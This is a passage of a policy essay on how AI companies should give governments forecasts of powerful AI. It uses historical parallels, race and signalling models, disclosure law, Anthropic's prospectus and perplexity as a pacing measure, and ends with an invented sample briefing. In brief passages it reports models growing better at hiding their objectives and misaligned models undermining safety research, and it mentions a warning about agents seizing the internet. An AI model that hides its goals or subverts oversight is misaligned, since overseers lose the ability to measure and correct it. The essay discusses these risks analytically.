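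A much closer parallel to a timeline briefing is a British report of July 1941 that changed American minds. The MAUD Committee, a group of scientists advising the British government, estimated that ten kilograms of uranium-235 would be enough for an enormous explosion, and that a bomb would fit in existing aircraft and could be ready in about two years. According to the Department of Energy's *The MAUD Report*, the British report was influential partly because American leaders, including Roosevelt, trusted the scientists behind it.

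James Conant, who helped run American war research, had wanted to put off the uranium work until after the war. He changed his mind that September. His reasoning, quoted in the Nuclear Museum's *Moving Forward* (2014), went from step 1 to step 2: "If such a weapon is going to be made, we must do it first."

Roosevelt was more cautious. On 9 October 1941, his science adviser, Vannevar Bush, briefed him on the project's cost and length and emphasised how uncertain it was. Roosevelt told Bush to move as fast as possible but not to go beyond research and development without permission, according to the Department of Energy's *A Tentative Decision to Build the Bomb*. Two months later, Japan attacked Pearl Harbor. By spring 1942, the project had a clear goal and plenty of money but too little time.

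The British report probably did more than Einstein's letter to speed up the American programme. But nobody can say how much the United States would have spent on a bomb if it had stayed at peace, so the war has to be counted as a cause too.

Some physicists remained cautious during the race. Edward Teller feared that a bomb could ignite the atmosphere and privately urged a delay for more calculations. His colleagues showed that ignition was improbable, but some were still worried when the government tested the first bomb in July 1945. The test came about two years later than the British report had suggested.

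The inference about Germany was wrong, since its programme never came close to a bomb. Einstein later said that if he had known this, "I would have never lifted a finger", according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Virtual Tour*. The British forecast also seems to have reached the Soviet Union, since internal discussions of the report in Britain probably gave Soviet intelligence its first hint of the bomb programme.

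### The missile gap

In the late 1950s many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was building intercontinental missiles sooner and in greater numbers than the United States. CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* traces this belief to a comparison between planned American forces and mistaken estimates of future Soviet ones. The errors were huge:

| Date of the US estimate | What it said about Soviet intercontinental missiles |
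| --- | --- |
| December 1957 | Up to 500 ready for use between mid-1960 and mid-1961 |
| February 1960 | 140 to 200 launchers by mid-1961 |
| September 1961 | 10 to 25 launchers at that time |

Even the last estimate was too high. By 1961 the Soviet Union had four of these missiles and the United States had 40, according to Emery-Xu and colleagues.

A 1968 paper in CIA's *History of the "Missile Gap"* (1970) says the intelligence estimates "contributed to" the crisis but "did not cause it". It blames the public habit of comparing estimated Soviet forces with American plans, and Soviet progress in missiles and space flight from 1957, including Sputnik, the first satellite. The agency was defending its own record in the paper, which it had prepared for its director to use with a new administration. Still, it admits it "grossly overestimated" Soviet prospects, and Sputnik would have alarmed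 Americans regardless of the estimates.

According to Greg Thielmann's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*, published by the Arms Control Association, the estimates until January 1960 described how many missiles the Soviet Union could deploy, but people read them as how many it would deploy. Anthropic made the same mistake in 2025 when it summarised its forecast on its website.

Several parties gained from the high estimates. The Air Force consistently gave higher numbers than the other services. John F. Kennedy used the estimates in his presidential campaign. Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev bragged that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages", and told his son that what mattered was that Americans believed in Soviet power. American officials therefore got inflated claims from both their own side and the Soviets.

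If Khrushchev meant his bluff to discourage the United States from competing, it failed. By 1965, the Americans had more than 1,000 intercontinental missiles. But they built most of these after correcting the estimates in 1961, so the false forecast can't fully explain the build-up. The forecast may have led to plans that were hard to cancel, or American leaders may have wanted a large force anyway.

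The missile gap illustrates step 2 better than step 3. It shows that officials can badly misjudge a rival for years and that the mistake can add to pressure for a larger weapons programme, but it is weak evidence that forecasts make engineers less careful.

### Manhattan Projects for AGI

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission advises Congress on the security implications of trade with China. Its annual report, sent to Congress on 19 November 2024 with its *2024 Executive Summary*, made 32 recommendations. The top one, MeriTalk reported, was for Congress to fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The commission defined AGI as systems at least as good as people across all cognitive domains.

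The commission's recommendation is the clearest example of an official body calling for an AGI race. It came more than three months before Anthropic and OpenAI sent their submissions to the White House, so those can't have caused it. Developers' earlier public statements might have, since Amodei had published his essay on powerful AI that October and companies had talked about AGI for years.

Congress has so far been less ambitious, settling for the Pentagon's committee on advanced AI.

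A developer may also have used a claim about a Chinese AGI project to seek government money. In 2017, Sam Altman told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project", according to a *New Yorker* investigation described in *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026). He was reportedly seeking billions of dollars for OpenAI. Intelligence agencies found no evidence of the project, and one official called the claim a "sales pitch".

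The allegation is hard for outsiders to check because it concerns a private conversation nine years earlier. According to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman's trustworthiness* (2026), the investigation, by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, also drew on memos compiled by OpenAI staff, including Amodei and Ilya Sutskever, who later founded rival companies.

If the account is accurate, Altman tried to take officials straight to step 2, and they stopped there because they could check his claim. A claim that a project already exists is easier to investigate than a forecast. An agency can look for Chinese laboratories, budgets and staff, but in 2017 it had no way to test a prediction about AGI in the 2020s.

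#### Does talk of a race make one more likely?

A developer can give the same forecast with or without a comparison to China, and the comparison may do more harm than the date. The CIA's 1968 paper treats public comparisons of American and Soviet forces as one cause of the crisis, though the American intelligence estimates of the 1950s did not themselves make such comparisons. Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that talk of an AI race is dangerous even if nobody is seriously racing, because it makes careful development and cooperation harder.

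A direct test would give one group of officials a forecast alone and another group the same forecast with a sentence about China, then compare the policies they chose. In the 2024 war games on AGI, participants' advice depended heavily on how they defined AGI, which suggests that wording could matter.

But developers don't control how officials frame a warning. When Amodei called for slower development in September 2026, Trump responded by bringing up China. Leaving China out of a briefing would not stop officials from thinking about it.

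### Would silence be safer?

One reply to the race objection is that officials were already competing. In 2017, Russia's president, Vladimir Putin, said that whoever led in AI would be "the ruler of the world". The American commission called for an AGI race in 2024, and DeepSeek's success in 2025 made many in Washington more worried about China.

This reply is only partly convincing, because a government that is already competing can compete harder. Whether a warning does more good than harm depends on how likely officials are to race without it. Suppose the chance of an AI disaster is 20% if the government races and 10% if it doesn't. A warning raises the chance of racing to 75%, but it also leads to better preparation, which cuts the risk of disaster by a fifth in either case. (All of these numbers are invented.)

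| Chance of racing without the warning | Risk of disaster without it | Risk of disaster with it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 20% | 12% | 14% |
| 60% | 16% | 14% |

The warning reduces the risk if the chance of racing was already above 40%, and increases it if the chance was lower. Karnofsky's advice against seeking governments' attention therefore made more sense in 2023, when fewer officials were thinking about AGI, than it does now.

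Another reply is that companies would race even if governments were not warned. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already compete with one another, and none of them can make its rivals slow down. In the game-theory model, five teams with an enmity of 1 and public information run a 67% risk, compared with 42% for two such teams. Armstrong and colleagues suggest merging teams and building trust between them, and a government that had been warned about powerful AI could encourage both.

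Government involvement could also make the remaining teams more hostile. Suppose two governments merge five companies with an enmity of 0.5 into two national projects with an enmity of 1. With public information, the risk falls only from 45% to 42%. With no information, it would fall from 20% to zero, but rival governments are unlikely to know so little about their own projects. An AGI project modelled on the Manhattan Project might therefore gain little safety from having fewer competitors.

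A developer can also explain the dangers of haste in the briefing where it gives the date. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a careful government has a 50% chance of beating its rival and, if it wins, a 10% chance that its AI will cause a disaster. A hasty government has a 70% chance of winning and, if it wins, a 30% chance of disaster. If the rival wins, its AI has a 10% chance of causing a disaster. Officials value their own success at 1, the rival's success at 0.5 and a disaster at 0.

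Officials who know only that hurrying improves their chance of winning will assume the risk is 10% whether they hurry or not. They expect a payoff of 0.77 from hurrying and 0.68 from being careful, so they hurry. If they also know that hurrying triples the risk, their expected payoff from it falls to 0.63, and they choose to be careful.

The warning about haste does not slow officials down if they think a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. Care is then worth 0.45 and haste 0.49, so they hurry despite knowing the risk. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, fear of coming second leads players to race however large the catastrophe would be, because holding back does little to protect a country that expects a rival to cause the same disaster.

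Other work gives more reason for hope. In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a lagging state does not use a risky technology until it catches up with the leader, if the two are only moderately hostile or the lagging state is not very capable. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could even lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. A lot therefore depends on how officials weigh losing to China against losing control of AI. A developer may be able to give them good evidence on whether its models can be controlled, but it has no special knowledge of how bad a Chinese victory would be.

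Anthropic's March 2025 submission gave a firm date for powerful AI but left out most of what the company had written in its Paris statement about losing control of AI. Officials who read only the submission therefore had more reason to hurry than those who had read both.

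## Should warnings be given in private, in public, or both?

A developer can publish its forecast and keep private briefings for evidence that it can't safely release. A forecast such as "we think there is a 35% chance by the end of 2028" reveals no trade secret, and outsiders can check it later. Test results from an unreleased model, however, might help a rival. So far, companies' public forecasts have been vague, and outsiders know very little about what companies tell officials in private.

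### What each channel allows

In a private meeting, a company can show officials an unreleased model, share internal measurements and answer awkward questions. A researcher may also give a franker guess there than in a document that lawyers have reviewed. But the company can tailor its account to the listener. It might stress competition with China to one senator and loss of control of AI to another, and neither would know unless they compared notes.

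A public statement gives everyone the same wording, so critics can compare it with earlier statements and check its forecast when the predicted date arrives. Customers and investors also hear it, which gives the company another reason to slant what it says.

The economists Joseph Farrell and Robert Gibbons studied this problem in *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (1989). They showed that a second audience can make a speaker more honest or less honest, depending on what the speaker wants from each. Suppose a company knows whether powerful AI is near. Officials who believe it is near will impose costly rules, and investors who believe it will bid up the shares. The table gives invented values for what the company gains if its listeners believe that AI is near:

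| Who believes it | If AI really is near | If AI is far off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Officials | −1 | −4 |
| Investors | +3 | +2 |
| Both | +2 | −2 |

A company that falsely claims powerful AI is coming gains less from investors than one whose claim is true, because its shares fall back when the AI doesn't arrive. Regulation is also a heavier burden for it, because it has to follow the rules without the income from powerful AI.

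This company would privately tell officials that AI is far off and investors that it is near, whatever the truth, so neither group should believe it. If it speaks publicly, it has to tell both groups the same thing. It then gains 2 by saying "near" if that is true and loses 2 if it isn't, so it tells the truth.

Publicity has the opposite effect if officials respond with help that is useful only when AI is near, such as quick approval for power stations. Suppose that convincing officials AI is near is worth 1 to the company if it is near and −1 if it is far off, because the company would then be paying for power it didn't need. In private, the company would tell officials the truth. In public, the investors' reaction raises the values to 4 and 1, so the company says "near" either way and officials learn nothing.

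An official should give more weight to a company's public forecast when it exposes the company to rules it dislikes than when it comes with a request for help. In 2025, most of OpenAI's and Google's requests were for help.

### The special channels that companies requested

Anthropic and OpenAI wrote their 2025 submissions for publication, but both also wanted private channels to the government.

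Anthropic asked for classified and unclassified channels modelled on the Information Sharing and Analysis Centers, through which companies in critical industries warn each other about attacks. The channels would carry news of hacking attempts and of people misusing AI models, especially foreign actors. Anthropic did not propose using them for its timeline forecast, which it published in the same document. It did want the agencies to give "strategic warning" of AI development by adversaries, so the secret forecasts it had in mind were about other countries.

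OpenAI's proposal was broader. Lehane suggested a single "front door" to the federal government, overseen by the Commerce Department, where companies could volunteer information about risks and "cutting-edge capabilities". Officials could test models on secure federal premises. In return, companies would get classified threat intelligence, protection for what they shared, an easier path to government contracts and relief from state laws on frontier models. Lehane counted 781 state AI bills that year.

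Unreleased capabilities are evidence about timelines, so a company could easily send a forecast through OpenAI's proposed "front door". But because the arrangement would be voluntary, a company could leave out its forecast if it expected unwelcome rules to result.

California has since required developers to share some information about risk privately. Under Senate Bill 53, signed in September 2025, large developers must send the state's emergency services office summaries of how they assess catastrophic risk from models they use internally. These summaries are exempt from the state's public-records law. The law doesn't require forecasts of when transformative AI may arrive, but a government could ask for them in the same way.

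### When private and public accounts differed

Private briefings leave little record, so it is rarely possible to compare them with public statements. On 19 January 2025, Jim VandeHei and Mike Allen of Axios reported that Sam Altman would hold a closed-door briefing for US officials at the end of the month, amid rumours of a breakthrough in AI agents. The next day Altman wrote on X that the hype was "out of control" and that OpenAI had not built AGI. According to the *New York Times*, OpenAI showed officials in Washington its online research tool, deep research, a few days before releasing it. Altman may have been as cautious in private as he was on X, but outsiders cannot check because what he told officials about timelines is not public.

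A clearer mismatch concerned regulation. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (2023), by Billy Perrigo of *Time*, reports that OpenAI argued to European officials in 2022 that its general-purpose systems should not count as high-risk under the EU's AI law. *Time* got the document containing this argument through freedom-of-information requests. By the time the article appeared, Altman was touring the world calling for AI regulation. The two positions don't strictly conflict, since a company can favour regulation in general and oppose one clause, but someone who had heard only the speeches would have misjudged what OpenAI wanted.

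The case closest to a timeline forecast is Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. METR judged that the public version understated the research speedup given in the private one. The public wording may have been true, but its readers could not have known that the company thought its research was going almost twice as fast.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked IPO prospectus details steep losses, rapid growth*, reported on 29 September that the leaked document warned that AI could end humanity. Anthropic kept that warning when it filed publicly four weeks later. This is weak evidence about what it says in private briefings, though, because a company drafts a prospectus knowing that it will have to publish it.

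### What the law forbids

Lying to the US government can be a crime even when the speaker is not under oath. Section 1001 of the federal criminal code prohibits knowingly and wilfully making a materially false statement in a matter within the government's jurisdiction, or hiding a material fact by a trick or scheme. The usual maximum sentence is five years. In Congress, it applies only to administrative matters and authorised investigations and reviews, so an informal chat with a senator may fall outside it. Perjury law covers sworn testimony.

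A forecast that turns out wrong isn't a lie, but a company that told officials it expected AGI in 2028 when it really expected 2035 would be misreporting its belief. Prosecutors would have to prove what the company believed, which would be hard if its staff disagreed, since someone there probably did expect 2028. Section 1001 also imposes no general duty to volunteer a forecast. California's law goes a little further and prohibits frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

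Listed companies also have to follow Regulation Fair Disclosure, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2000. If a company gives important unpublished information to brokers, fund managers or shareholders who are likely to trade on it, it must also tell the public. The rule doesn't cover officials unless they hold the company's shares and seem likely to trade, so a listed company can usually brief them in confidence. Insider-trading law still applies to the officials, as Congress confirmed for its own members in 2012. These rules began to matter more to Anthropic on 19 November 2026, when its shares started trading on the Nasdaq (Revell, 2026, *Anthropic makes stock market debut*).

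Securities law also restricts what companies can say when they are about to list, because promoting the shares too early can count as an illegal offer. When Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had confidentially submitted a draft filing, it gave almost no details and cited Rule 135, which permits such short notices. In September, Dario Amodei still published a warning with a date attached, about a swarm of agents seizing the internet.

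A forecast is legally riskier in the prospectus itself. Congress gave established listed companies some protection from lawsuits over forecasts that come with meaningful warnings, but it excluded initial public offerings. In *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015), the Supreme Court held that investors can sue over an opinion in such a filing if the company did not sincerely hold it or made it misleading by leaving out facts. A careful lawyer would therefore have good reason to remove a date for powerful AI, even if the founders sincerely believed it.

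### What Anthropic told investors

According to *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026), Anthropic warned in its S-1 filing that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and acknowledged that some people at the company share this concern. It also told investors that its models increasingly do its research, including safety research, and that misaligned models could undermine that work. Some models have become better at hiding their objectives, so the company's ability to measure their alignment may decline.

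None of the warnings quoted by Nolan, Ortutay or Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, includes a date for powerful AI or a probability of catastrophe. Amodei has given both elsewhere. Besides the September warning, he has put the chance of AI destroying humanity at 10% to 25%, as Nolan notes.

Anthropic's business plan reveals more about its expectations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, writes that the core of the plan is "closing the loop", which means using AI to build better AI, and that Anthropic claims it will lose to its rivals otherwise. Mills puts its computing commitments at $750 billion. A company that commits that much presumably expects AI to improve greatly within a few years, but investors have to work this out for themselves.

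Mills considers Anthropic's filing "unusually candid" and counts 69,800 words of risk factors, compared with 15,600 in Meta's IPO filing. But Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic played the danger down "quite a lot" and mentioned existential risk only briefly.

They are judging different things. Anthropic disclosed a very wide range of possible harms, but not how likely it thinks they are. Prospectuses encourage this, because companies list remote risks next to likely ones to protect themselves from lawsuits. For its investor website, Anthropic chose a passage from the founders' letter that describes faster science, economic growth and cures for disease. Ortutay reported that the same letter acknowledges that AI can be used "for ill as well as good".

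The filing was also an incomplete guide to what Anthropic would do next. Mowshowitz concluded from it that the company would accept outside evaluators but would slow down only if the whole industry did. Eleven days after the shares began trading, Anthropic announced its training delay, which did not depend on what its rivals did. The company may have changed its mind after the filing.

An ordinary company might worry that such a step, or a frightening forecast, would harm its shareholders. Anthropic has more freedom because it is a public benefit corporation. According to the cover of its filing, it must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people affected by its conduct and the long-term benefit of humanity.

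### The case for discretion

Secrecy is easiest to defend for technical evidence. A detailed account of how a company uses AI to speed up its research could help competitors do the same. Anthropic removed material from METR's published review for this reason. A foreign government might also learn from such an account.

Private briefings also protect a company from having its words used against it. Senator Moreno quoted Anthropic's public probabilities of disaster as examples of panic-mongering, and a company that expects the same treatment may prefer to give its figures in private. Officials, too, can ask basic questions in private without looking foolish, and can change their minds without having to back down publicly.

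The risk of alarming rivals is a weaker reason to hide the forecast itself. Amodei has published early dates for powerful AI since 2024, so any foreign government that cares has read them. Secrecy can also attract attention. The historian David Holloway describes in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994) how the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed in 1942 that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission. He inferred that they were working on a bomb and wrote to Stalin to urge a Soviet programme.

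### The case for openness

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, described the dangers of secrecy in *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025). He thinks a company that automates its own research may keep its best systems in-house and tell only a few executives and officials about them. A small group under competitive pressure would then decide whether the systems were safe, without outside experts to catch its mistakes. It would also gain enormous power over everyone else.

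On this view, briefing the White House in private isn't enough, because it only adds a few officials to the group. In a 2024 article for *Time*, Kokotajlo and Dean Ball, who later worked on the AI Action Plan at the White House, proposed that companies tell the public when they first observe a major new capability, even in a model they haven't released. The two disagree about how dangerous AI is, which makes their agreement on disclosure more persuasive. The proposal would give officials and their critics the same evidence about how fast AI is advancing, though a company might have to describe a capability without explaining how it was developed.

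Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is more concerned with how people speak. In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), he argues that listeners are more likely to dismiss a worry when the speaker sounds embarrassed about it than when the speaker presents it as obvious and sensible. He wants people to voice their real fears instead of milder ones that seem more respectable. Anthropic did roughly the opposite in March 2025, when it left deception by AI models out of its submission to the White House.

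Soares relies mostly on his own conversations, and people who agree to talk to him may be unusually receptive. Amodei may also have lost a meeting with the president because he spoke plainly.

Somewhat broader evidence comes from Britain. *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI* (2025), by Leticia García of ControlAI, describes the group's meetings with more than 70 members of the UK's parliaments and assemblies between late 2024 and May 2025. ControlAI campaigns for binding rules on the most powerful AI. Few of the lawmakers were up to date on AI or its risks, but more than a third went on to support the campaign publicly. They had time to ask questions in private before putting their support on record.

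These results don't show that bluntness caused the support, since ControlAI had no comparison group that heard a softer message. Lawmakers who accept such a meeting may already be interested, and they give up little by signing a statement. ControlAI also doesn't sell AI, so a developer making the same argument would face more suspicion.

### Can staff correct a company's account?

Employees are the people most likely to notice if their company tells officials something it doesn't believe. In *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Kokotajlo, wrote that AI companies know a great deal about their systems that the public doesn't, and have only weak obligations to tell governments. They asked companies to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body.

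A dispute at OpenAI shows that sharing information can be risky for staff. On 9 October 2026 the company announced that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for a "breach of trust". OpenAI said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information, and that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Associated Press, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

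The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said he was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR, the outside evaluator, and replied that talking to METR was his job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's messages about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing what the researchers shared and what they were allowed to share. Both accounts could be partly true, because the information an evaluator most needs is often what a company most wants to protect. Either way, colleagues thinking of contradicting the company can now see that they may be dismissed for it, but they don't know exactly what is allowed.

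Neither side has said the dispute was about a timeline forecast. The dispute still matters for forecasts because outside estimates of how fast AI is speeding up research depend partly on what staff tell evaluators. METR's review of Anthropic, for instance, would be less reliable if the employees it interviewed had been afraid to speak.

The law gives such employees only limited protection. California's Senate Bill 53 protects staff who work on catastrophic risks if they report a specific and substantial danger to the state's attorney general, federal authorities or certain people inside the company. It doesn't clearly cover a conversation with METR, and a misleading date for AGI may not count as such a danger. Staff can sometimes give their own forecasts openly, as Evan Hubinger has done at Anthropic. They take a bigger risk if they reveal the internal evidence an official would need to judge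 those forecasts.

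## What should a candid briefing contain?

A candid briefing can fit on one page. It defines an ability and a test for it, gives the chance that the ability will arrive by each of several dates, rates the strength of the evidence, and lists the results that would change the forecast. It also reports disagreement inside the company and what the company stands to gain, and leaves policy requests to a separate document. US law doesn't require developers to write anything like this. The EU's 2025 Code of Practice comes closest, because its signatories agree to estimate when their models will reach the next level of risk.

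### What goes on the page

The briefing should describe the predicted ability in plain words, because labels have become even less reliable in Washington. On 29 September 2026, Trump signed an order telling the federal government to say "Super Intelligence" instead of "AI" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). An official who follows the order could read "superintelligence by 2030" as a forecast of something the office already uses.

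Someone who thinks AGI is hype should be able to run a forecast's test and reach the same verdict as the company. In *The Checklist*, Bowman proposed a similar standard for safety policies, called the "LeCun Test" after Yann LeCun, an AI researcher who doubts that AI will cause a catastrophe. A policy passes if it would keep a company safe even when the person in charge of the policy thinks worries about AGI are mostly nonsense. The pass mark for a forecast's test has to be fixed in advance, since Bowman expected transformative AI to come on "gradually and somewhat ambiguously". The test also has to be hard enough to stay useful as AI improves. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) notes that the abilities that matter for AI research are getting harder to measure as they improve.

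The briefing should give probabilities for several arrival dates and for "later or never". The company should say whether a date means the first working system or the first one on sale, and whether it assumes that development continues at full speed.

Officials need to know which evidence outsiders have checked, which only the company has measured and which claims are judgement. They also need the best rival explanation of the evidence. METR reported that much of what it saw inside Anthropic had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to put it together. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist began in 2024, offers one rival explanation. OpenAI's models started improving about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's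 models sped up similarly in late 2025, and nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic was perhaps just getting the same benefit later.

The two readings imply different timelines. A new training method might double the pace of progress once, whereas AI that speeds up its own development could keep raising it. METR tentatively credits AI with most of the current acceleration but, as Lorica notes, thinks other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. A company that told officials only that AI is speeding up its own development would be hiding a reason for doubt.

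The company should also say in advance which results would change its forecast, and by how much. Otherwise it can claim that any result confirms the forecast. It needs more than one measure, because the conclusion can depend on which one it picks. Epoch AI checked four measures of AI ability for signs that progress had sped up around the time reasoning models arrived, and found them in three. The exception was based on a coding test that allows a model only five attempts and no outside tools.

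An average of staff views can hide a serious split. If half a company's researchers expect powerful AI in 2028 and half expect it in 2040, the median is 2034, a year none of them expects. An anonymous poll would show the split, and the company can add the views of named leaders who disagree with the official forecast.

The statement of interests should be specific. On the day of Trump's order, Altman said OpenAI would delay selling shares to the public until it could "make confident safety decisions". Basu notes that the company was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in private funding at the time. Any timeline briefing OpenAI gave that week should have mentioned the fundraising.

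Policy requests belong in a separate letter, so that an official can accept the forecast and reject the requests. Amodei's June proposals combined the two. The page introducing them included a statement to policymakers that AI was going to "improve rapidly over the coming months" and a request for new laws, but no probabilities. In the letter, a company could state the lowest probability at which it would still make each request, so that officials can see which requests depend on the forecast.

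### Perplexity as a warning sign

OpenAI proposed one measurable sign on 22 November 2026. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), the company's chief scientist argued that developers should compare their models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. He released OpenAI's own record and acknowledged that it would show competitors more clearly where the company stood.

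Language models read text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Before each token, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) explains how to calculate the model's loss, or log-perplexity, from the probabilities it gave to the tokens that really came next. The loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of those probabilities. Raising *e* (about 2.72) to the power of the loss gives the perplexity.

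Suppose two models have read "She put the kettle" and have to predict the rest of "She put the kettle on and made tea", with each word counting as one token:

| Next word | Older model's probability | Its negative log | Newer model's probability | Its negative log |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| on | 80% | 0.22 | 90% | 0.11 |
| and | 25% | 1.39 | 40% | 0.92 |
| made | 50% | 0.69 | 60% | 0.51 |
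| tea | 40% | 0.92 | 50% | 0.69 |
| Average (the loss) | | 0.80 | | 0.56 |
| Perplexity | | 2.24 | | 1.74 |

A perplexity of 2.24 means the older model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice between 2.24 equally likely words. A perfect predictor would have a loss of 0 and a perplexity of 1.

OpenAI measures loss on some of its own code, which it keeps out of training. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, and models began to solve open mathematical problems once the loss fell to about 0.76, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). This means the typical probability that the models gave to the right token rose from about 37% to 47%, which looks small for such a large change in ability.

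The improvement was also uneven. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), METR fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's figures for models since 2022. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. A drop of 0.1 would take four and a half years at the old rate and less than eight months at the new one.

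#### What the jump means for timelines

Nobody knows how far the loss has to fall before a model can do a given job, so an official can't infer from these figures that powerful AI is coming seven times sooner. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as pointing out that no one predicted which abilities would appear at which level of loss.

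The fast rate may not last either. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), on the discussion site LessWrong, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and then fixed the problem. Two years of accumulated research and unused computing power would then have reached the models all at once. If so, the steep line mostly shows OpenAI catching up, and progress should slow once it has. The explanation is informed guesswork, but it fits the pause before the jump. By Mowshowitz's reading of the graph, OpenAI's loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later.

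Some of the jump could also be measurement error, a possibility raised by the philosopher Toby Ord. Mowshowitz doubts this, but OpenAI admits that its set of test code is small. Two broader measures of ability, one from Epoch AI and one from METR, show no similar break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). To explain the difference, METR researchers hypothesized on 5 December that models may vary in how much they gain from writing longer answers.

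Pachocki thinks AI could help bring a burst of advances in training methods as early as 2027. This gives an earliest date but no probability, so even a company that had just published its most sensitive measurements left officials to guess how likely it thought such a burst was.

#### Kaplan's objections

Pachocki also wanted to use perplexity to slow AI down. Developers would agree on limits for the loss and cross each one only after they had become better at understanding and monitoring their models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own loss curve and called loss "an excellent research tool", but saw three problems with using it as a limit.

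Pretraining loss misses much of what makes models capable because it does not measure later training. After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which teaches a model to solve problems and write code by rewarding good answers. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) points out that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its later reasoning model o3 had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. An official who watched only the loss between 2023 and late 2025 would have thought OpenAI had stalled during a period of rapid progress.

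Kaplan also thinks the measure is easy to game. For instance, a company could keep a model's loss on code above the limit by putting less code in the pretraining data, and teach it to program later.

His last objection is that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan warned "may be a more dangerous path". Developers could also use the wait to find better ways to train models.

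Companies' figures are also hard to compare because each developer tests on its own code and may split text into tokens differently. In the kettle example, the older model's total loss was 3.22 over four tokens, or 0.80 per token. If its developer had treated "made tea" as one token and the model had given the phrase the same probability, the same total would be averaged over three tokens, and the same model would look much worse, with a loss of 1.07.

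Most of these objections are stronger against using loss as a limit than against using it as a warning sign. A company gains less by gaming a number that triggers no rule, and officials can follow one company's loss over time without comparing it with a rival's. In a briefing, loss is useful alongside a test of finished models, so that officials can see progress in both stages of training.

### A sample briefing

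The company, the test and all the numbers in this example are invented.

> **Forecast of AI that can do skilled remote work**
> Example AI, 11 January 2027
>
> 1. *What we are forecasting.* We are forecasting when an AI system at any company, released or not, will first pass the Remote Work Test. The test is a set of 200 projects from ten occupations, each of which takes a skilled professional about two weeks. To pass, the system must complete 80% of them without human help, to a standard that independent experts accept.
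> 2. *How likely it is.* We put the chance at 12% by the end of 2027, 30% by the end of 2028, 45% by the end of 2029, 55% by the end of 2030 and 75% by the end of 2035. The other 25% covers later dates and never. If the leading companies agree to slow down for a year, our figure for 2028 falls to 18%.
> 3. *Our evidence.* Our best model scores 38%, up from 14% a year ago. An outside evaluator repeated the test and got 36%. We think AI makes our research about 1.5 times as fast, but nobody outside the company has checked this. We used judgement to turn these results into dates. We may be wrong if last year's gain came mainly from one new training method, because progress would then slow.
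> 4. *What would change the forecast.* We will repeat the test on 1 July 2027. If our best model scores above 60% (we put the chance at 25%), our figure for 2028 will rise to 54%. If it scores from 45% to 60% (a 50% chance), the figure will be 28%. If it scores below 45% (a 25% chance), the figure will fall to 10%.
> 5. *Disagreement.* We polled 60 technical staff anonymously. The middle half of their estimates for 2028 ranged from 15% to 50%. Our chief executive says 50% and our head of testing says 20%.
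> 6. *Our interests.* We are trying to raise $5 billion this spring, and forecasting a short timeline helps us do that. We would lose money if the government had to approve our models before release.
> 7. *Policy requests.* We have sent these separately.

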